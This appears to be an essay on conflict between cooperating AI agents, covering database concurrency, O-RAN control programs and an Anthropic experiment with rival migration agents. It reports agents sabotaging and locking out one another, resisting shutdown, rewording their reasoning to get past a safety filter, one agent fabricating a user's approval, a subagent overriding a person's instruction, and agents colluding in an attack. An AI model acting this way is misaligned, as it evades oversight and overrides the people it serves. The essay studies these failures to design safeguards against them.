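With optimistic writes, an agent's write fails if the data has changed since the agent read it. This check would have stopped the analytics agent from overwriting the support agent's correction to the customer's address. *S-Bus* (2026) adds the check to agents' shared data, which several popular frameworks leave unprotected.

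Locks and optimistic writes both come from databases. *Position* (2026), which calls for methods designed for agents, points out that a database operation takes microseconds while a language model takes seconds to minutes. An agent that thinks while it holds a lock makes the other agents wait, and a failed write can waste several minutes of expensive work. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) therefore recommends locks when wasting model time would be worse than losing the collaboration that locks prevent.

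*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured these costs on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict. In one pair, agent A had to repair every online service that was running a faulty version. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one service so that the copy could later handle a small share of real traffic. A listed the faulty services before the trial copy existed, and B read the service's version before A repaired it. B therefore built its copy from the faulty version, and both agents reported success.

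File ownership would not have prevented this, since A changed only existing services and B only created new ones. B made its mistake because it read something that A was about to change. If either agent had finished before the other started, the trial copy would have ended up with the right version. Computer scientists call a result serializable if it matches what the agents would have produced by working one after another in some order.

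Across the ten pairs, uncoordinated agents finished about 1.5 times as fast as agents that took turns, but only 13% of their trials ended correctly. With locks, agents were only 1.04 times as fast as when they took turns. They read so much at the start that they often locked each other out, and deadlocks occurred 0.81 times per trial. With optimistic writes, agents worked at 0.93 times the speed of taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens because they had to start again after a conflict.

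Lyu and colleagues' own system notifies an agent when code or data it has read changes, and the agent then repairs only the work that depended on the changed part. The system can also undo writes made in the wrong order. Agents worked 1.4 times as fast as when they took turns, and their results were correct almost as often. In five of 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a notice mattered. Locks and optimistic writes would do better on ordinary tasks, where agents conflict less often.

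*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) compares private copies with file ownership in a controlled experiment. In both conditions, a manager agent divided the work among several others. In one, the agents shared a workspace and were told to keep to separate files. In the other, each had a private copy. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the table shows their average scores.

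| Task | One agent | Shared workspace, separate files | Private copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software libraries | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Reproducing research papers | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |

Instructions to use separate files helped with the libraries, where the manager could see which files depended on which, but not with the research papers, where the manager had to invent the structure. Private copies worked better than these instructions in both cases, which suggests that isolation has a benefit beyond the division of tasks. Cursor's account lacks this sort of evidence. On the libraries, however, the group with private copies cost about four times as much as one agent and took more than twice as long.

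Private copies may also share more than operators expect. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), agents with separate working folders still share one version history, and a user's permanent approval of a command in one folder usually applies in all of them. *Claim Plane* (2026) says that separate folders "isolate bytes" but do not show that two planned changes are compatible. It proposes that agents declare what they intend to change before they start.

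Locks alone don't stop an agent from repeating work that another has finished. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, studied this in June 2026 with a system that logs every claim, lock and completed task. At the largest size tested, 32 simulated agents chose tasks from a common pool:

| Arrangement | Completed work that was duplicated | Conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 |
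| Locks | 64% | 138 |
| Locks and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 |

The agents were simple scripts, not language models, and were written to skip any task that the record listed as finished, so the 0% is unsurprising. Agents that ignore the record would do worse. The effect of locks on conflicting edits is also uncertain, because a separate run with more competition for each task had 192 conflicting edits with locks and 104 without coordination. The more useful result is that a lock disappears when a task ends, so agents also need a lasting record of finished tasks.

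### Applying the independence test to database records

In a customer database, the independence test applies to records and fields instead of files. Under the access limits described earlier, the support and analytics agents can't overwrite each other's data. Their tasks still aren't independent, because the analytics agent reads the case notes the support agent writes. A score based on yesterday's notes usually does little harm, but the overlap matters more when an agent makes a decision that depends on a field another agent writes.

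Suppose the company allows each customer at most $100 in credits. The support agent records goodwill credits in one field, and the analytics agent now uses another field to record discounts for customers who may leave. Both agents check the same customer, see zero in both fields, and each decides to give $60. Each then writes only to its own field, and the customer ends up with $120. If the agents had acted in turn, the second would have seen the $60 already given and offered no more than $40.

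Separate permissions don't stop an agent from acting on data that another agent has since changed, and neither does a lock on the field it is about to change. An optimistic check works only if it covers every field the agent read. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* describes a related problem, in which checks that cover only writes miss an agent that reads old data and passes its conclusion to others without writing anything.

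The database can enforce the limit with a single instruction that adds the $60 credit only if the two credits would total $100 or less. The agent does its thinking beforehand, so any lock lasts a fraction of a second instead of minutes. If the instruction fails, the agent reads the new total and can make a smaller offer. A fixed quota of $50 per agent would also enforce the limit, but it would leave credit unused when one agent needs more than $50 and the other needs less.

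The independence test must also cover records that don't exist yet. If the analytics agent searches for every overcharged customer while the support agent is adding complaints, it may miss the latest ones, as agent A missed the trial copy. The analytics agent should count any record that would match its search as something it has read, even if the record is added later. If a new match appears before it acts, it should repeat the search.

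Private copies are less useful for live data than for code. Lyu and colleagues note that companies often can't copy a production database for each agent and merge the versions later. Companies also can't take back a sent email or, in many cases, a payment, so Lyu and colleagues' system delays such actions until agents earlier in the order have finished.

None of these methods sets priorities between the agents. If a customer has $40 of credit left and both agents try to use it, the database can keep the total to $100, but the company has to decide whether the money is better spent on an apology or a discount.

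## Different goals for the same object

When two agents both want the last $40 of a customer's credit, the company can at least split it between them. Some conflicts can't be settled by splitting. Suppose the support agent is instructed to keep an account open until the customer's complaint is resolved, and the coding agent is instructed to close every account unused for a year, because forgotten accounts are a security risk. If a customer complained 13 months ago, never got an answer and hasn't logged in since, the support agent has to keep the account open and the coding agent has to close it.

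This is the hardest case for the fourth premise, that the boundaries between roles leave nothing on which two agents both have a claim. The two jobs are different and the instructions are perfectly clear. Let S₁ be the set of states that satisfy the first agent's instructions, and S₂ the set that satisfies the second's. The agents' goals are incompatible if

S₁ ∩ S₂ = ∅.

Here S₁ contains only "open" and S₂ contains only "closed".

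More precise instructions can make this worse, because they usually allow fewer states. Suppose one agent must move a program to a faster programming language and another must move it to a language that catches more errors. Rust might satisfy both. If their instructions name Rust and Go instead, one of them has to fail. Extra detail helps when it adds an exception. If the coding agent's instructions exempted accounts with unresolved complaints, they would allow this account to be open or closed, and both agents could accept an open one.

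### Three languages for one backend

The rival-migration experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 tested what agents do when S₁ and S₂ don't overlap. In each run, three copies of one model worked on separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers. A fourth machine held a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. One copy had to move the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs for each of six models.

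The agents soon found that something was interfering with their work, and all the models quickly assumed it was deliberate. They began to sabotage one another and protect their own versions by shutting down each other's programs, disabling accounts and disguising what their own programs were doing.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

- By force, when one agent shut the others out by removing their access.
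- By passivity, when all but one of the agents refused to take any further part.
- By truce, when all three agreed to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way.
- Unsettled, when none of these happened within four hours.

| Model | How its runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | About 60% by force, with dozens unsettled |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, with some lockouts that later became truces |
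| Sonnet 5 | Second-highest share of truces |
| Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, sometimes after a lockout |

Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each Other* quotes the 60% figure from Business Insider. Sonnet 5's ranking comes from *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary of Anthropic's chart.

Mythos 5's 98% amounts to about 118 of 120 runs, but in some of those runs one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concluded that models that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better, and may take forceful action sooner.

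Anthropic also reported one such conflict outside the experiment, which it found while monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5. The agents were supposed to be solving maths problems, but a faulty set-up sometimes started them in the same folder, with shared files, tools and rate limits. Many shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was stopping them because of words in their reasoning, so they used different words.

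These agents came into conflict even though their goals were compatible, since one agent can find the correct answer without preventing another from finding it too. Separate folders and rate limits would probably have kept them apart. The three migrating agents, however, needed the same backend, so separate folders would only have postponed their conflict until one tried to install its version. Anthropic calls such conflicts very rare and found only this one in the traffic it monitored.

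In both cases, the agents misjudged what was happening to them. An agent whose work keeps disappearing can't easily tell a colleague with different instructions from an attacker or a fault. Telling each agent who else is working on the backend, and why, would help. Some agents in the experiment did work out that the others had conflicting instructions, and they then stopped escalating, but the choice of language for the backend still had to be settled.

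### How administrator rights led to lockouts

Suppose each agent in the experiment had only been able to install a new version of the backend. The Rust agent installs its version, the Go agent replaces it, and the TypeScript agent replaces that. This wastes time, but every agent can still continue, so they have a chance to find out why their versions keep getting replaced.

The agents had administrator rights on the fourth machine, so they could also change who had access to it. Removing the others' access, unlike replacing their work, takes away the rights they would need to undo the change. It also gives an advantage to the agent that acts first. If all three try to lock the others out and are equally fast, each has a one in three chance of ending up in control. An agent that waits while the other two try has no chance.

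One Mythos Preview agent noted that revoking the others' rights might harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against "an infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable" ("prod" is the version that customers use). A backend that changes language every few minutes may well be worse for customers than one in the wrong language. But nobody had asked the agent to decide which language the backend should use, and it was considering forcing its choice on the others.

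Under least privilege, the agents couldn't have locked each other out, but they could still have replaced each other's versions. Anthropic didn't repeat the experiment with agents that lacked administrator rights, so we don't know how many of the forced endings would have become truces or stayed unsettled.

### Rival instructions and complementary roles

A defender of specialization could object that all three agents had the same role, with conflicting instructions about how to do it. A manager responsible for the backend would have chosen a programming language before assigning anyone to the work.

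I think this objection is mostly right about what the experiment measures. Anthropic had no comparison group of agents with complementary jobs, so its results can't show how much specialization reduces conflict. They also can't show how often conflict occurs. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that the researchers supplied both the contradictory tasks and the administrator rights, which rarely occur together in normal use. Anthropic also tested only its own models, with three copies of the same model in each run. Copies tend to make the same choices, so they may also have made the same hostile assumption.

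The experiment does show that distinct, clearly worded assignments are not enough to prevent conflict. No agent could have confused an assignment to use Rust with one to use Go. Such a conflict can also arise without a careless manager. Three departments set up the company's agents without consulting one another, and each could reasonably choose a language for a backend it considered its own.

A better test of specialization would keep the same backend, access rights and time limit, and change only the agents' jobs. One agent might make the backend faster, another cheaper to run, and a third more secure. Engineers who manage mobile phone networks have studied roughly this kind of conflict for more than a decade.

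### Complementary programs in mobile networks

In an open radio access network (O-RAN), a mobile operator can install control programs from different companies to manage its base stations. One program might save energy, while another balances the load by spreading phones evenly across cells, the areas that the base stations serve. The faster programs, called xApps, adjust the network at intervals from 10 milliseconds to one second. They aren't usually built on language models, so they differ from the agents discussed so far. But they do different jobs for the same operator, which makes them a fairer test of the fourth premise than three rival migrations.

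These programs still come into conflict. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) surveys 106 papers on the subject and uses three categories from the O-RAN Alliance, the industry group that writes the specifications. The examples below come from *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025).

| Conflict | What happens | Example |
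|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two programs set the same parameter to different values | Two programs both change how much radio capacity each group of users gets |
| Indirect | Two programs change different parameters that affect the same result | One program changes capacity and another changes transmit power, and both affect download speed |
| Implicit | A program's change harms another's results through a side effect | One program changes a cell's bandwidth, which alters the capacity that another program is dividing up |

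*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) criticises the O-RAN Alliance's definitions of indirect and implicit conflicts for leaving the difference hard to understand. The distinction depends partly on what the operator knows. An operator with a record of which parameters affect which results can look for indirect conflicts in advance, but an implicit conflict involves a link that isn't in the record.

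The customer who received $120 in credits was the victim of an indirect conflict, because the two agents' separate fields counted towards one limit.

Saving energy and balancing load can also conflict indirectly, even when each program works as intended and changes only its own parameter. Suppose the energy program lowers the transmit power of one cell, and phones near its edge switch to a neighbouring cell. The neighbouring cell is now too crowded, so the load-balancing program, which controls when phones switch, sends some of them back to the first cell, where the signal is weaker than before.

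### Two requests for one transmit power

Direct conflicts are easier to follow because both programs change the same setting. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) studies a direct conflict over a base station's transmit power. One program raises the power to improve coverage when some phones have a weak signal, and the other lowers it to save energy.

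Engineers measure signal strength in dBm, and a number closer to zero means a stronger signal. Suppose the coverage program asks for 1 decibel more power and the energy program asks for 1 decibel less in the same half-second. If r is the weakest signal now, and Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the requested changes, the predicted signal is

r + Δ⁺ + Δ⁻ = r + 1 − 1 = r.

The operator wants the signal to stay at −95 dBm or above. Predictions can be wrong, so the system adds a margin of error of 3.36 decibels in each direction, based on earlier mistakes. It then decides whether the conflict needs any action:

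| Weakest signal now | Predicted range | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −90 dBm | −93.36 to −86.64 | Allow both requests |
| −95 dBm | −98.36 to −91.64 | Hold back the power cut and wait |
| −102 dBm | −105.36 to −98.64 | Block the power cut |

In the first case, even the worst prediction meets the operator's minimum, so the conflict doesn't harm coverage. The requests cancel out and the power doesn't change. In the third case, even the best prediction falls short, so only the request to increase power takes effect.

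The system can't wait forever in the uncertain cases. After a set number of delays, it allows as much of the power cut as it can while keeping the worst prediction at the minimum. With a weakest signal of −92.5 dBm, that is

−92.5 + 1 − 3.36 + 95 = 0.14 decibels,

or 14% of what the energy program asked for.

In a simulated network of 13 base stations and 117 devices, the method made 30% fewer unnecessary interventions and used energy about as efficiently as a fixed order of priority. It was 2.6% more efficient than leaving the conflicts alone. These gains are modest, but they show that an operator doesn't have to resolve every conflict between its programs. When the signal is strong, the two programs' demands overlap completely but neither suffers much, similar to what happens in ecology when food is plentiful.

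Other systems try to find conflicts before they affect anyone. According to *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), PACIFISTA runs the programs in a sandbox, measures how badly they interfere, and blocks combinations that exceed a set threshold. Another system, GRAPHICA, uses machine learning to predict all three types of conflict and identify which program is causing the conflict.

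None of these three results comes from a live network. The first comes from a simulator, PACIFISTA works in a sandbox, and GRAPHICA learns from datasets of conflicts. Wadud and colleagues surveyed the wider literature and found that simulation dominates research on older self-managing networks, while O-RAN studies often use test networks and data. Researchers have few labelled examples of conflicts. They also rarely evaluate implicit conflicts from beginning to end or check whether a resolution worked.

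The O-RAN evidence therefore shows that complementary roles can produce incompatible demands, but not how often this harms customers. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* notes that conflicts aren't guaranteed even when an operator runs several programs together. The risk may grow, though, as operators plan for networks with potentially hundreds of xApps. With 100 xApps, there are 4,950 pairs to check, not counting conflicts that arise only when three run together.

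### Truces and contests

Agents can compromise on transmit power because they can set it to a value in between. The agents migrating the backend had no middle option between Rust and Go, and nobody had given them a rule for choosing. Some worked out their own settlements.

In many of the successful truces, agents apologised in messages attached to their code, removed their sabotage, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to step in. Once the conflict has begun, this is about as good an outcome as the company could hope for, because it leaves the backend working and the decision with someone who has the authority to make it.

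In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest, comparing the performance of the Rust, Go and TypeScript versions and agreeing to keep the winner. The agent working on Rust supported this partly because it expected to win, and described the plan as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up the backend gracefully.

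A contest can be honest and still favour the agent that proposes it, because the choice of criterion can decide the result. Suppose the company cares about speed and about how easily its staff can maintain the code, and each version gets a mark out of ten for both:

| Version | Speed | Ease of maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 9 | 4 |
| Go | 7 | 7 |
| TypeScript | 5 | 9 |

If speed counts for a share w of the final score and maintenance counts for the rest, Rust scores 4 + 5w, Go scores 7 and TypeScript scores 9 − 4w. Rust wins if w is above 0.6, TypeScript wins if w is below 0.5, and Go wins in between. Whoever chooses w therefore chooses the winner, even if every mark is accurate. In a contest based only on speed, w is 1 and Rust wins.

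The contest ended the sabotage, and the company might have preferred the Rust version. But *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that two of the three users had their requests dropped in a deal they knew nothing about. The company could have kept the useful part of the contest by having the person responsible for the backend choose the criterion, preferably before any agent started writing code, though it would still have paid for three migrations and used only one.

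An agent's willingness to give up its task for the sake of the group isn't always desirable. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that secretly worked together to attack another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. One of them reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Anderson argues that developers face a difficult balance between agents that pursue their own tasks so eagerly that they may end up in turf wars and agents that defer to one another so readily that they may collude. High truce rates are therefore encouraging only if the agents also refuse bad agreements.

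### Owners and priorities

The simplest way to prevent a direct conflict is to let only one agent change the object. The company could let only the support agent change an account's status. The coding agent would then have to request a closure, and the software would block any attempt to close an account directly.

This settles who decides, but it doesn't ensure a good decision. The support agent's job is to keep customers happy, so it might reject every closure, even for accounts that criminals could easily take over. Departments in firms have similar disputes when one controls something another needs. An owner's instructions should therefore cover everyone's interest in the object, which makes its role less specialized.

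Ownership also has little effect on indirect conflicts. Even if the operator gave the energy program sole control of transmit power and the load-balancing program sole control of when phones switch cells, the two would still push the same phones back and forth. To prevent that, someone has to limit the result that both programs affect, as the database did with the $100 of credit.

When agents can't all succeed, they can follow a stated order of priority. For the company's accounts, a single sentence could establish that an unresolved complaint takes precedence over the security clean-up, so neither agent has to negotiate or guess. Someone with authority over both jobs has to set the priorities, because each department would probably put its own job first.

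A fixed order of priority can be wasteful. If coverage always takes precedence over saving energy, the energy program is overruled even when every phone has an excellent signal. The triage method avoids this by protecting coverage only when the signal might fall below the minimum. The company could similarly close an account despite an open complaint if somebody appears to have broken into the account.

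### Arbiters that can enforce a decision

Nobody can write a priority rule for every conflict in advance, so some decisions have to go to an arbiter. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) describes a design by Adamczyk and Kliks that intercepts the control programs' messages and checks them for direct and indirect conflicts. Another design tests proposed actions in an emulated network before the real network carries them out. Unlike the migrating agents, both designs can deal with a conflict before anything is overwritten.

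The arbiter needs power over the shared object. *The Agents Called a Truce* reports that the chief executive in Anthropic's game-building experiment had none. It couldn't cancel work or control budgets, and there was no single task list that it alone managed. For the backend, only the arbiter would be able to install a new version, and the three migrating agents would submit their work to it.

Agents shouldn't be able to treat each other's word as authority. During Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5, a person told a supervisor agent and its subagent not to edit a running job. Both acknowledged this, but the subagent edited the job anyway, citing an instruction from the supervisor as approval. An arbiter that is itself an agent should be able to choose between other agents' requests, but not to approve something that a person has forbidden.

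### When an agent should stop and ask

Sometimes a person has to settle the conflict. Nobody had told the migrating agents which language the company preferred, and they couldn't have found out by inspecting the backend. An agent in this position should stop changing the shared object, leave it in a working state and ask.

"Ask if you are unsure" is a weak instruction because an agent that believes it is under attack may not be unsure. The operator can instead specify events that the software can detect and respond to. For example, if two agents replace each other's version of the backend twice within an hour, the software could block further changes and restore the last version that worked. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping such restore points for long tasks, and instructing or training agents to ask for clarification instead of filling in missing details.

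The answer also has to come from a real person. In one case Anthropic found, Mythos 5 made up a message from a user confirming a change to an experiment, then made the change. If the software lifts its block only after a person approves the change through a separate login, a made-up message won't lift it.

Agents may ignore a person's answer even when it is genuine. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The agents were wrong about a fact rather than pursuing conflicting goals, and the models are now old. Still, the case is a reason to have the software enforce a pause while a person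 decides.

People are also slow. If 50 agents each ask one question an hour and each answer takes five minutes, the company needs more than four people who do nothing else. A mobile network that makes a decision every half-second makes 7,200 an hour for a single cell, too many for people to approve individually. People can set the minimum signal and the order of priority beforehand and review only the cases those rules don't cover. Choosing a language for a backend is a much better use of a person's time, since it happens once and the work takes hours.

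The question must also reach the right person. An agent will naturally ask the user who gave it the task. If the three migrating agents had done this, one user would have said Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript, and the conflict would have remained. The company needs to record who is responsible for the backend, as well as who is responsible for each agent.
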